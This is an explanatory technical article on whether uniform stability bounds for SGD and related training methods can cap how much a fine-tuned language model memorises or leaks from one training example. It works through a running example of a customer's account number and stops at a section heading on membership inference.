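# Can stability bounds limit what a fine-tuned language model memorises from one training example?

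## What is being asked, and in what terms?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of existing writing to assign probabilities to text. Along with the general patterns of a language, it can retain details of single documents, including names and numbers that occurred only once. Stability bounds might limit this memorisation. They are proven limits on how much a trained model can change when one example in its training data changes. Learning theorists developed them to explain why trained models also work on new data, and whether they can limit memorisation is a separate question.

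Suppose a company adapts an existing language model to its business by training it further on 10,000 customer messages. One message contains a customer's nine-digit account number, which appears in none of the others. Before releasing the model, the company wants to know whether the model can reveal that number.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. At each step, the training program takes a few messages, computes how badly the model predicts them, and shifts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) a little in the direction that lowers the error. The program usually takes the messages in random order, so two runs on the same data end with slightly different weights.

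It matters which part of the data the model has to predict. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up for chat models, in which each example consists of an input and a target reply, and training lowers the error on the reply alone. An account number that appeared only in the input would influence the weights, but training would never directly reward the model for predicting it. The company in this example trains on the text of the messages themselves, so the model has to predict the nine digits.

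Nothing earlier in the message reveals the digits, either. Schwarzschild and colleagues planted secret codes in fine-tuning data and found that models could learn a code from a few repetitions when the input left it out. When the input included the code, models learned to copy it and could barely recall it once it was removed. The test examples in *TRAP* (2026) also leave the answer out of the input. They ask for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number missing from the applicant's file, so a model can answer correctly only by memorising it.

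### Loss, probability and nats

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. It gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, the log-loss of the text:

ℓ(x) = −ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

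With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The probability is p = e^(−ℓ), so reducing ℓ by one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7, and reducing it by 2.3 nats multiplies the probability by ten. Some authors use base-2 logarithms and report bits; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Suppose the bank assigned the account number at random. A model with no information about it can do no better, on average, than giving each digit a probability of one tenth. The loss is then 2.30 nats per digit and 20.7 nats for all nine digits, which corresponds to a probability of one in a billion. The total is the same however the model splits the number into tokens. For example, if it uses three tokens of three digits, the loss is 6.9 nats per token.

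One occurrence in the training data can be enough to lower that figure a great deal. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" once to about five megabytes of newspaper text and trained a small network on the result. An artificial secret planted to measure memorisation is called a canary. After training, the canary's log-loss was 14.63 bits (10.1 nats), a probability of about 1 in 25,000. None of the other billion possible numbers had a loss as low. The runner-up differed from the canary in a single digit, and the model rated it about 15 times less likely. The network was tiny by present standards and was trained from scratch, so the experiment shows only that such memorisation is possible, and how often it happens in fine-tuned models has to be measured.

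### Three meanings of "reveal"

The company's worry could refer to any of three things, and researchers measure them differently.

Counterfactual memorisation is how much better models predict an example when it was in their training data than when it was not. Vitaly Feldman proposed the idea in 2020 for models that sort items into classes, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried it over to text. If A is the training procedure, S a random selection of the available examples, and M a measure of how well a model predicts the example x, then

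mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

where E denotes an average over the selections and over the randomness of training. The company could estimate this by fine-tuning many times with the message and many times without it. If the digits cost 20.7 nats on average without the message and 13.8 nats with it, the counterfactual memorisation of the number is 6.9 nats. Zhang and colleagues took the share of correctly predicted tokens as M. Log-loss is a finer measure, since it also registers changes too small to alter the model's best guess.

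Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data. The standard test gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it continues with the rest, with the model choosing the likeliest token at each step. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, object that real users can draw random outputs as often as they like. If one attempt produces the secret with probability q, then n attempts produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 90% gives the number of attempts that an attacker needs:

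| Loss on the account number | Probability per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20.7 nats | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 2.3 billion |
| 13.8 nats | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million |
| 6.9 nats | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 4.6 nats | 1 in 100 | 230 |
| 0.7 nats | 1 in 2 | 4 |

An attacker who collects hundreds of wrong numbers and one right one still has to identify the right one. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues point out that this is often possible, because there are independent ways to check a card or phone number.

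A membership inference attack uses a model to determine whether a given example was in its training data. Here the attacker already has the message, including the account number, and learns only whether the model was trained on it. That can still do harm. For instance, if the company trained only on messages from customers in arrears, the attacker learns that the customer was in arrears. In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains a set of reference models, some with the example and some without it, and compares the target model's loss on the example with the losses of both groups.

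A model can memorise an example in some of these senses but not others. The fall from 20.7 to 13.8 nats makes the number a thousand times more probable, so the model has memorised it in the counterfactual sense, and an attacker who holds the message and has good reference models may well detect that. But someone who does not know the number would still need millions of attempts to obtain it. The canary experiment had a similar outcome, according to Robohub's *evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, an account by the same researchers. Given "the random number is", the model did not produce the nine digits, although it rated them above every alternative. It did complete the number when the prompt also included the first four digits.

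Larger experiments show the same gap between detecting an example and extracting it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) attacked a model with 140 million parameters and picked out the 1,000 texts that looked most like training data. Of these, 713 were training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. The researchers could extract none of the 713 with meaningful probability, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that membership inference reached a score of 0.97 in some settings, where 0.5 is chance, while the extraction rate was zero. The distinction between detection and extraction also applies to fine-tuning, but these figures do not, because both groups trained their models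 from scratch.

A model's training text can also be extracted without being counterfactually memorised. Suppose the account number once leaked onto a public web page, and the original model learned it there. The fine-tuned model then produces the number whether or not the company includes the customer's message. Removing the message would not protect the customer, and an attacker could not tell from the output whether the message was in the fine-tuning data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this effect in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They deleted texts that a model could complete word for word from its training data, then retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, mostly because near-copies remained in the data or because the text followed a simple pattern. Morris and colleagues give the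 example of a sum, which a model may answer correctly because it can add.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, take the stricter view that successful extraction always implies membership, but not the reverse. This is nearly true by definition for the training data as a whole, since text that was never in the data cannot count as extracted. But it does not establish which part of the data the text came from. The company's question is about one message in one fine-tuning set, and extracting that message's text does not imply that the message was in the set.

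Counterfactual memorisation and membership inference are more closely related, but they can still give different results. Counterfactual memorisation is an average over many training runs, whereas an attacker usually has a single model. If the message lowers the loss on the digits by one nat on average, but the random order of training moves that loss by several nats from run to run, the effect is real but the attacker does little better than chance. The opposite can also happen, depending on how memorisation is measured. A fall in loss from 20.7 to 18 nats may leave all the model's best guesses unchanged, so that a score based on correct tokens is zero, while an attack that uses the loss itself detects the difference.

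### Neighbouring datasets and uniform stability

All three notions concern the effect of having one particular example in the data, and so does stability theory. Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except for one example, which is either missing from one of them or replaced by another. Let S be the company's 10,000 messages, and let S′ be the neighbour of S in which a complaint about a late delivery replaces the customer's message.

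Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the notion of stability that most later work uses. They treated training procedures without randomness. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, adapted the definition to randomised training, which includes fine-tuning. Write A(S) for the model that procedure A produces from S, and ℓ(A(S), z) for its loss on a text z. The procedure has uniform stability γ if

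|E ℓ(A(S), z) − E ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ γ for all neighbouring S and S′ and for every z

where E averages over the randomness of training. In words: whichever dataset one starts from, whichever example one changes and whichever text one tests, the expected loss moves by at most γ. The number γ is the stability constant, and a smaller constant means a more stable procedure. Bousquet and Elisseeff wrote β for it. The letter γ, which Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, use, leaves β free for another constant that the proofs need.

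The original definition concerns removing an example, while the version for randomised training concerns replacing one. The constant for replacement is at most twice the constant for removal. Replacing the customer's message with the complaint means removing the message and then adding the complaint, and each step changes the loss by no more than the constant for removal.

Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. If no single example can change the loss much, the model's low training error cannot come from fitting the peculiarities of individual examples. Uniform stability is the strongest of several definitions they give, and the weaker ones, which average over datasets or test texts, are also enough for this purpose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes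 uniform stability as "deliberately stringent". That stringency suits the company, because an average over 10,000 messages could look excellent even if one account number leaked.

Theorists generally prove such a bound for a randomised procedure by using a coupling. They imagine training on S and on S′ with the same starting weights, order of examples and random draws, so the changed example is the only source of difference between the two runs. The proof then limits how much that example can make the runs differ.

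### Proof and test

The company could instead test its model by prompting for the account number, running membership attacks, or planting canaries and trying to recover them. Each test covers only the examples and attacks that someone thought to try, and Schwarzschild and colleagues note that a dataset's owner may not know which records are easiest to recover.

Results can also depend on the rest of the training data. In one experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bank customers' queries in which they had planted four-digit codes. When every code appeared four times, the typical code ranked roughly 970th among the 10,000 possibilities. When other codes appeared more often, the typical code that appeared four times ranked first. They conclude that low extraction risk under one test protocol is insufficient evidence of low risk under another.

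A proof of uniform stability would cover every message, every dataset around it and every text anyone might test, and the company would have it before training began. It would hold only for the training procedure and assumptions in the theorem, and it would be useful only if the constant were small enough. A bound of 50 nats on the change in loss could be true and still be vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out, because the loss on the account number is only 20.7 nats to begin with. The question is whether anyone can prove a bound that is small compared with 20.7 nats for language model fine-tuning as companies do it.

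## How does coupling two training runs prove a stability bound?

Uniform stability compares the average loss of the models that random training can produce from S with the average loss of those it can produce from S′. A coupling pairs these models through a joint distribution over weights (W, W′), in which W alone has the distribution of A(S) and W′ alone has the distribution of A(S′). The person writing the proof can choose any dependence between W and W′ that preserves these two distributions.

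The two runs usually share their starting weights and all random draws, so at every step both use the example at the same position in their datasets. If training uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, both runs switch off the same part. The pairing is valid because each run, taken alone, is an ordinary training run on its own dataset. The pairing is used only in the proof, so nobody has to train the second model.

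For any coupling and any test text z,

|E ℓ(W, z) − E ℓ(W′, z)| ≤ E |ℓ(W, z) − ℓ(W′, z)|

The left side is the same for every coupling because it depends only on the two separate distributions, but the right side changes with the pairing. Every coupling therefore gives an upper bound, but some give much smaller ones than others.

Suppose the loss on the account number ends at 10 nats for half of the possible orderings of the data and at 14 nats for the other half, and that replacing the late-delivery complaint with another message doesn't change the loss for any ordering. The expected loss is 12 nats for both datasets, so the true change is zero. If the paired runs share their ordering, their losses are always equal, and the bound is also zero. If each run has its own independent ordering, the losses differ by 4 nats half of the time, which gives a valid but loose bound of 2 nats.

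*A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) defines the distance between two random outcomes as the smallest average distance that any coupling achieves. It also shows that choosing the best pairing at each step need not give the best pairing overall. In its example, two programs each toss a coin for x and a coin for y, but in opposite orders. The results have identical distributions, so the true distance is zero. But a proof that pairs only the coins tossed at the same step cannot prove a mismatch probability below one half.

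### A model with one weight

Take a model with a single weight w, whose loss on a number z is (w − z)²/2. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight moves, is w − z. A training step with step size α (also called the learning rate) moves the weight against the gradient:

w ← w − α(w − z) = (1 − α)w + αz

Let α be between 0 and 1, and run two coupled copies on neighbouring datasets of n numbers, one containing z where the other contains z′. When both copies draw a shared number, the αz terms cancel and the gap between the weights shrinks by the factor 1 − α. When they draw the changed number, the gap shrinks by the same factor and then grows by at most α|z − z′|. If the program picks numbers at random, this happens with probability 1/n. The expected gap after t + 1 steps is therefore

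E δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − α) E δₜ + α|z − z′|/n

It starts at zero and rises towards |z − z′|/n, never exceeding that value however long training lasts. No coupling could give a lower long-run limit, because the model estimates the average of its data, and replacing z with z′ moves that average by exactly |z − z′|/n.

With 10,000 numbers, half 0 and half 1, replacing a 1 with a 0 gives an expected gap of at most 0.0001 between the two runs when they share the same random draws. If they drew independently at a step size of 0.1, each would fluctuate around the average separately, and the typical gap would be about 0.13 however large the dataset.

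The figure of 0.0001 is an average over runs with very different final gaps. When the copies draw the changed number, the gap jumps by 0.1, and it then takes 44 shared steps to fall below 0.001. Most runs end with almost no gap, but a few that drew the changed number near the end finish with a gap up to a thousand times the average.

### Two constants and a recursion

Hardt and colleagues extended this argument to models with any number of weights, measuring the gap δ as the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. Their proofs need two constants that describe the loss.

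The Lipschitz constant L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change as the weights move, or equivalently the maximum length of the gradient. The proof uses L to bound both how far the weights move and how much the loss changes. One training step with learning rate α moves the weights by at most αL, and two models whose weights are δ apart differ by at most Lδ in their loss on any text. Because of the second bound, parameter stability, a limit on the distance between weights, implies uniform stability. The reverse does not hold, since two networks can have distant weights and still make the same predictions.

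The smoothness constant β is the largest rate at which the gradient itself can change as the weights move. It controls what happens on shared examples. Two runs that use the same example still take slightly different steps, because they compute its gradient at different weights. With one weight, the two gradients differ by hδ, where h is the average curvature of the loss between the two positions, so the step multiplies the gap by |1 − αh|. In the example above, h was 1 everywhere. In general the multiplier depends on the range of curvatures that the loss allows, and Hardt and colleagues show that the same limits hold with many weights:

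| Type of loss | Curvature h | Step size α | Largest multiplier on a shared example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | from μ to β, with μ above 0 | at most 1/β | 1 − αμ |
| Convex | from 0 to β | at most 2/β | 1 |
| Non-convex | from −β to β | any | 1 + αβ |

A convex loss never curves downwards, so it has no ridges or separate valleys. A strongly convex loss also curves upwards at some minimum rate μ. (Hardt and colleagues call this rate γ, but here γ is the stability constant.) Language models have non-convex losses, and two runs on either side of a ridge can move apart even when they train on the same text.

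Write η for the multiplier. The growth recursion follows:

- on a shared example, δₜ₊₁ ≤ η δₜ
- on the changed example, δₜ₊₁ ≤ min(η, 1) δₜ + 2αₜL

The term 2αₜL is the worst case, in which the two runs take the longest possible steps in opposite directions. The bounds for the three types of loss all come from this recursion, with different values of η.

### Convex losses

When the loss is convex, shared examples never widen the gap. The changed example adds at most 2αₜL with probability 1/n, so the expected gap grows by at most 2αₜL/n per step. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L gives the first theorem:

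γ ≤ (2L²/n) Σ αₜ

Aguirre and colleagues give the same proof by tracking the current gap plus the total push still expected before training ends. This sum never increases on average. At the start the gap is zero and the expected pushes add up to (2L/n) Σ αₜ. At the end no pushes remain, so the sum is just the gap, which is therefore at most (2L/n) Σ αₜ on average.

Dividing by n does not make the bound smaller for a larger dataset if the step size and number of passes stay the same. With a constant step size α, K passes through the data take Kn steps, and the bound becomes 2αL²K, which does not depend on n. Each pass includes the changed example once, each visit to it moves the runs apart by at most 2αL, and the assumptions don't guarantee that other steps bring them back together. If the program shuffles the data and goes through all of it on each pass, the limit on the gap holds in every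 run as well as on average.

Using batches of b examples leaves the convex bound the same, because the changed example is b times as likely to appear in any given step but has only 1/b of the weight in that step.

Some common training techniques reduce the constants. Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound. Hardt and colleagues model dropout as setting part of the gradient to zero, which shortens the push from the changed example. They also note that gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a chosen length, limits L. But clipping limits only the factor of L that bounds the step length. The other factor, which converts distance to loss, still depends on how steep the loss is.

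A strongly convex loss behaves like the one-weight model. Shared examples shrink the gap by 1 − αμ at each step, and the expected gap settles at no more than 2L/(μn). The bound is

γ ≤ 2L²/(μn)

for any number of steps. The step size has cancelled out, because larger steps increase the pushes and the shrinkage in the same proportion. The theorem requires the weights to stay within a bounded region, since the gradient of a strongly convex loss grows without limit further out and L would otherwise be infinite. For the one-weight model with all numbers and weights between 0 and 1, both L and μ are 1 and the theorem gives 2/n, twice the largest gap found directly. The factor of two comes from allowing for steps in opposite directions.

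### Non-convex losses and the late first encounter

Without convexity, every shared example may stretch the gap by 1 + αβ. With a constant step size the recursion gives

E δ_T ≤ (2L/(βn)) ((1 + αβ)ᵀ − 1)

which grows exponentially. If αβ is 0.01, then 3,000 steps can multiply an early gap by about nine trillion. At that point a much cruder argument does better. Neither run can move further than its own steps carry it, so the gap never exceeds 2αLT, and the loss never changes by more than 2αL²T. This is n times the convex bound, and it holds for any two datasets, however different.

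To get a useful result, Hardt and colleagues let the step size shrink as c/t, where t is the step number and c is a constant. A gap that opens at step t₀ can then grow only by a factor of about (T/t₀)^(βc) by step T, which is polynomial in T rather than exponential. A gap that opens in the first few steps could still become very large, so they also used the fact that a gap is unlikely to open that early.

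Two coupled runs are identical until they first use the changed example. They have the same weights, use the same examples and take the same steps. In a shuffled dataset the changed example is equally likely to be anywhere, so the probability that it appears within the first t₀ steps is t₀/n. With independent random draws the probability is at most that. The proof divides the runs into two groups:

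- If the changed example appears within the first t₀ steps, the proof makes no attempt to follow the gap. It assumes the largest possible difference in loss, which is 1 if the loss always lies between 0 and 1. This contributes at most t₀/n to the average.
- Otherwise the gap is still zero at step t₀, and the steps have become small. The recursion from there on contributes at most (2L²/(β(n − 1))) (T/t₀)^(βc).

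The cut-off t₀ plays no part in training, so the proof can use whichever value makes the sum smallest. That gives

γ ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1))

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose L, β and c are all 1 and training makes two passes through 10,000 examples, or 20,000 steps. These constants make the arithmetic easy and do not describe a language model. The best cut-off is step 200. The changed example has a 2% chance of first appearing before then, which adds 0.02 to the bound. Runs in which it first appears later add another 0.02, for a total of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

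The bound requires the step size to shrink very steeply. By step 200 the steps are 0.5% of their original length, and all 20,000 steps add up to only about ten times the first. A larger c allows more training but weakens the bound. As βc grows, the power of T approaches 1 and the bound approaches T/n, which exceeds 1 after a single pass and so rules nothing out.

Bounding the first group's contribution also requires a ceiling on the loss. Log-loss has no ceiling because it rises without limit as the predicted probability approaches zero. Anyone applying the theorem to a language model therefore has to cap the loss at some value M, which makes this contribution M t₀/n.

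Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, counteracts the stretching. If its strength is λ, the multiplier falls from 1 + αβ to 1 + α(β − λ), so the decay removes the stretching entirely only if λ is at least β.

### Why full-batch training loses this argument

Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient over all n examples at every step, so the changed example contributes to each step with weight 1/n. The two runs therefore have no initial period in which they are identical, and there is no random example order to average over.

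For convex losses, it makes no difference to the stability bound whether each step uses the full batch or one example, because a push of 2αL/n at every step has the same average as a push of 2αL with probability 1/n. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, proved a uniform stability bound for full-batch training on smooth convex losses. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, found that the two methods are similarly stable in every convex setting.

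For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability bound for full-batch training, and they sketched how stability might fail. Charles and Papailiopoulos turned the sketch into a worked example. Their model has one weight, w, and its loss on an example (x, y) is (w²x² + wx − y)². Apart from the changed example, half of the data are copies of (−1, 1) and the other half are copies of (−½, 1). The average loss has two minima, with a local maximum between them at about w = 0.598. At that maximum, the slopes from the two halves of the data are −0.486 and +0.486, so they cancel.

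If training starts there, the two versions of the changed example send the full-batch runs in opposite directions. The runs descend into different valleys, and their losses on a suitable test point end up at least ½ apart. This is true for every n, so a larger dataset does not bring the gap below ½.

If the program uses one example at a time with a step size of 1, the first step almost always uses an ordinary example. That step moves both runs together from 0.598 to about 0.11 or 1.08, well clear of the ridge, and they then descend into the same valley. They can separate only if the changed example comes first, which has probability 1/n. The expected difference in loss therefore falls in proportion to 1/n.

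The full-batch failure occurs only if training starts very close to the ridge, within a range that narrows roughly in proportion to 1/n. Random starting weights would rarely fall inside that range. Fine-tuning usually offers less of this protection, since it starts from an existing model's weights, and a uniform bound has to allow for the worst case.

### Can a better proof give smaller bounds?

For convex losses, the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Chen, Jin and Yu showed that a linear loss attains their full-batch bound, and the same idea works when training on one example at a time. Let the loss be −zw, and let the changed example be z = L in one dataset and z′ = −L in the other. The gradient does not depend on the weight, so shared examples leave the gap between the two runs' weights unchanged, and each visit to the changed example adds exactly 2αL. The expected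 loss on a test point with z = L therefore differs between the runs by (2L²/n) Σ αₜ, which equals the theorem's bound.

In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on randomly chosen examples. They constructed a convex loss whose stability constant is at least (L/(2n)) Σ αₜ and a strongly convex one whose constant is at least 1/(16μn), so the bounds of Hardt and colleagues have the correct dependence on n and the number of steps. They also found a non-convex loss for which, with a constant step size, the constant grows exponentially with the number of steps. That loss is smooth but need not satisfy the Lipschitz condition. If L is finite, the crude limit of 2αL²T still applies.

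They also state an improved bound for non-convex losses with shrinking steps. For step sizes a/(βt) and more than one pass through shuffled data, it is 2L²Tᵃ/n¹⁺ᵃ. A small example shows that this cannot be right as stated. Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0. On every ordinary example the loss is −w²/2 for |w| ≤ 1 and continues as a straight slope beyond that, so L and β are both 1. One dataset contains only ordinary examples, and the other replaces one of them with an example whose loss is −w. The step sizes are 1/t.

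The run on the first dataset stays at 0 because the gradient on top of the ridge is zero. The other run also stays at 0 until some step k, when it meets the changed example and moves to 1/k. Every later step carries it further down, and without the straight slopes it would reach about T/k². With 10,000 examples and 20,000 steps, it ends at least 1 away from 0 whenever k is 140 or less. This has a probability of 1.4%, so the expected gap between the runs is at least 0.014, and so is the expected change in the loss −w. The improved bound would allow only 0.0004, so the original theorem is safer to use until someone repairs the improved one.

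### Kinks, momentum and rounding

The smoothness condition excludes losses with kinks, where the gradient jumps, such as |w|, which has a kink at zero. If two runs with this loss have weights +0.001 and −0.001, one step on the same example with step size 0.1 moves them to −0.099 and +0.099, which widens the gap between them about a hundredfold. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input, have kinks of this kind.

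Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how much this matters when the loss is still convex. The gap can now grow at every step. But convexity ensures that the gradients on a shared example never point the runs away from each other, so only the square of the gap grows steadily. With a constant step size, the expected gap is at most

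4L(α√T + αT/n)

The second term resembles the smooth case, but the first does not shrink as the dataset grows. Bassily and colleagues proved that the first term is unavoidable, up to a constant factor, for full-batch training and for repeated passes through the data, if the model has enough weights. In a single pass with the standard step size, proportional to 1/√n, this term is as large as the region in which the weights may lie, so the bound is vacuous. The bound becomes useful again if training takes about n² steps, each much smaller. When the order of the data is fixed in advance, a bound of the same form holds for every order, so it also covers unlucky runs that an average can hide.

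Momentum complicates the proof. Many training programs keep a running average of past gradients and use it in every update. Once the two runs have used the changed example, their averages differ, so their next steps differ even on a shared example. Li and Daescu (2026), in *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability*, point out that a proof then has to track both the gap between the weights and the gap between the running averages. They combine the two into a single quantity that shrinks over time, but only for strongly convex losses. According to the review of earlier work in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026), when the loss is merely convex, the stability constant of Nesterov's accelerated method, a well-known form of momentum, can grow at least exponentially with the number of steps. Adam, the usual method for training language models,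 keeps running averages of both the gradients and their squares, so the theorems for plain gradient steps do not cover it.

All of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers store weights with limited precision. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) analyses training in which every weight must be a multiple of some spacing Δ and the program rounds each update accordingly. The losses it considers are convex, smooth and Lipschitz, which is the most favourable case apart from strong convexity.

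If the program always rounds to the nearest multiple, full-batch training is no longer stable. Changing one example in n alters the average gradient only slightly, but that can be enough to push an update across a rounding threshold. One run then moves by Δ at every step while the other stays where it is, so the stability constant can grow in proportion to T and does not fall as n grows.

Training on one example at a time gives a tighter bound, because the two runs usually round the same update. For a model with one weight, the bound is (2αL + Δ)LT/n, which is close to the exact-arithmetic result when Δ is small. With two or more weights, rounding can push the runs apart even on shared examples, and the bound becomes proportional to T²/n as long as T is below n.

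Some programs round up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on which multiple is closer. Shin and Park extended the coupling to this case by letting both runs use the same random numbers for rounding. For training on one example at a time, the expected gap is at most

8αLT/n + min(1, T/n) · √(2ΔαL√d · T)

where d is the number of weights. The second term increases with the fourth root of d, which is about 178 for a model with a billion weights. Some dependence on d is unavoidable, as they show with an example in which it appears after a single step. They use the coupling only for upper bounds, and their lower bounds hold however one pairs the runs, so a cleverer coupling would not remove them.

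The analysis covers weights stored on an evenly spaced grid and gradients computed exactly. Much low-precision training instead keeps a high-precision copy of the weights and rounds only during computation. Floating-point numbers, the more common format, are unevenly spaced, and Shin and Park leave a full treatment of them to future work.

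## What does a small stability constant say about memorisation and leakage?

The step from stability to memorisation is shortest for a classifier, a model that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined how far a training procedure A memorises the label yᵢ of example i in a dataset S:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[A(S) labels xᵢ as yᵢ] − Pr[A(S without i) labels xᵢ as yᵢ]

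The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If a model correctly labels a photograph of a rare bird in 95% of the runs that include it and 15% of the runs that leave it out, the photograph's score is the difference, 0.8. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5.

A procedure has uniform prediction stability γ if changing any one example shifts the probability of any set of labels, for any input, by at most γ. The memorisation score is one of these shifts, so it cannot exceed γ. If γ is 0.05, the bird photograph can get its correct label in at most 20% of the runs that include it. The cap holds for every example in every dataset, including outliers and mislabelled examples. (It also has a price, since Feldman proved that it costs accuracy when much of the data consists of rare cases.)

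Defining uniform stability in terms of loss gives the same result. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the expected loss is the probability of an error, and the memorisation score is how much training on the example lowers that probability.

### Average memorisation and the gap between training and test error

Averaged over all examples, memorisation equals something that developers measure routinely. Draw n examples independently from one source and pick any of them. A model trained on all n labels it correctly with a probability that averages out to the training accuracy. A model trained on the other n − 1 has never used it, so for that model it is an ordinary test example, and the probability averages out to the accuracy on new data. Subtracting one from the other gives

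average memorisation = expected test error − expected training error

where the test error is that of models trained on n − 1 examples. (Feldman's lemma has the two errors in the opposite order. This must be a slip, because it would make memorisation negative whenever a model does better on its training data.) A classifier that gets all of its training examples and 80% of new ones right has an average memorisation score of 0.2.

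The identity also holds for log-loss. If the company's model has an average loss of 150 nats on its training messages and 155 nats on held-out messages, then including a message in training lowers the loss on it by about 5 nats on average. Uniform stability caps this effect for each message, so it also caps the average. Hardt and colleagues used this to bound the gap between training and test loss.

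A small gap is weak evidence about any single message. If including one message lowered its loss by 20 nats and including the other 9,999 had no effect on their own losses, the gap would be 0.002 nats per message, which is too small to notice.

### From expected loss to a single training run

Suppose a proof gives the company a stability constant of 0.006 nats for the loss on the account number. Including the customer's message can then lower the expected loss by at most 0.006 nats, from 20.7 to 20.694. But this bound applies to the average over training runs, and the company will release only one model. Uniform stability alone would allow the message to lower the loss by 10 nats in half of all runs and raise it by 10 nats in the other half.

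The coupled proof rules this out, because it bounds the expected absolute difference between the two runs' losses, in which rises and falls cannot cancel. Call this bound ε, and let W and W′ be the weights from the paired runs with and without the message. If the message lowers the loss by g nats or more with probability p, those runs alone contribute at least pg to the average difference, so pg is at most ε. This is Markov's inequality:

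Pr[ℓ(W′, x) − ℓ(W, x) ≥ g] ≤ ε/g

With ε = 0.006 and g = 20, the probability is at most 0.0003. In other words, the message can make the account number 20 nats more likely in at most 3 of every 10,000 training runs. Smaller falls could be more common:

| Fall in loss | New probability of the number, starting from 1 in a billion | Largest possible share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats | 1 in 2 | 0.03% |
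| 13.8 nats | 1 in 1,000 | 0.04% |
| 6.9 nats | 1 in 1 million | 0.09% |
| 2.3 nats | 1 in 100 million | 0.26% |
| 0.1 nats | 1 in 905 million | 6% |

The table assumes that the run without the message gives the number a probability of one in a billion. That run could give the right number a higher probability by chance, but this is unlikely. No model can give a probability of 1 in 100,000 or more to more than 100,000 different numbers, so a randomly assigned account number is among these with a probability of at most 0.0001. If the released model gives the number a probability of one half, then either the run without the message gave it at least 1 in 100,000 or the message lowered the loss by at least 10.8 nats. The probability that either happens is at most 0.0001 + 0.006/10.8, or about 0.07%.

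The cap depends heavily on whether ε is measured per token or over the whole text. Training programs usually report the average loss per token. If ε is 0.006 nats per token and the model splits the account number into three tokens, the loss on the whole number can change by 0.018 nats, and the cap on a 20-nat fall rises from 0.03% to 0.09%. For a passage of 100 tokens the cap rises to 3%, and beyond about 3,300 tokens it exceeds 100% and so gives no limit.

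The company also needs a bound on the loss for the digits alone, given the text before them. If ε covered only the total loss on the message, the digits could become 20 nats more likely while the other words became 20 nats less likely, leaving the total unchanged.

Theorems for non-convex losses often cap the loss at a ceiling and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so their constants have to be converted back to nats. If 1 stands for 25 nats, a constant of 0.006 means 0.15 nats, and the probability of a 20-nat fall is at most 0.75%. The ceiling must be above 20.7 nats, or the bound would miss part of the fall.

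### Expected probability is harder to control

An attacker's chance of guessing the number in one attempt is e^(−ℓ), and the average of this chance can change enormously while the average loss stays the same. Suppose that including the message lowers the loss from 20.7 to 0.7 nats in 1% of runs and raises it by 0.2 nats in the rest. The expected loss barely changes, but the expected probability of the number rises to about 0.005, five million times its previous value, because the few runs with a low loss dominate the average.

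Expected loss on its own therefore gives only a lower limit on expected probability, because E e^(−ℓ) is at least e^(−E ℓ). The coupled bound does give an upper limit, because rises in loss in some runs can't offset falls in others. Suppose the loss without the message is 20.7 nats in every run. An average fall of 0.006 nats raises the expected probability most if the loss drops to zero in 0.03% of runs and stays the same in the rest. The expected probability is then about 0.0003.

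That chance is small, but 290,000 times the chance of guessing the number blindly. If the loss fell by 0.006 nats in every run instead, the probability would rise by only 0.6%.

### Small changes can reveal membership

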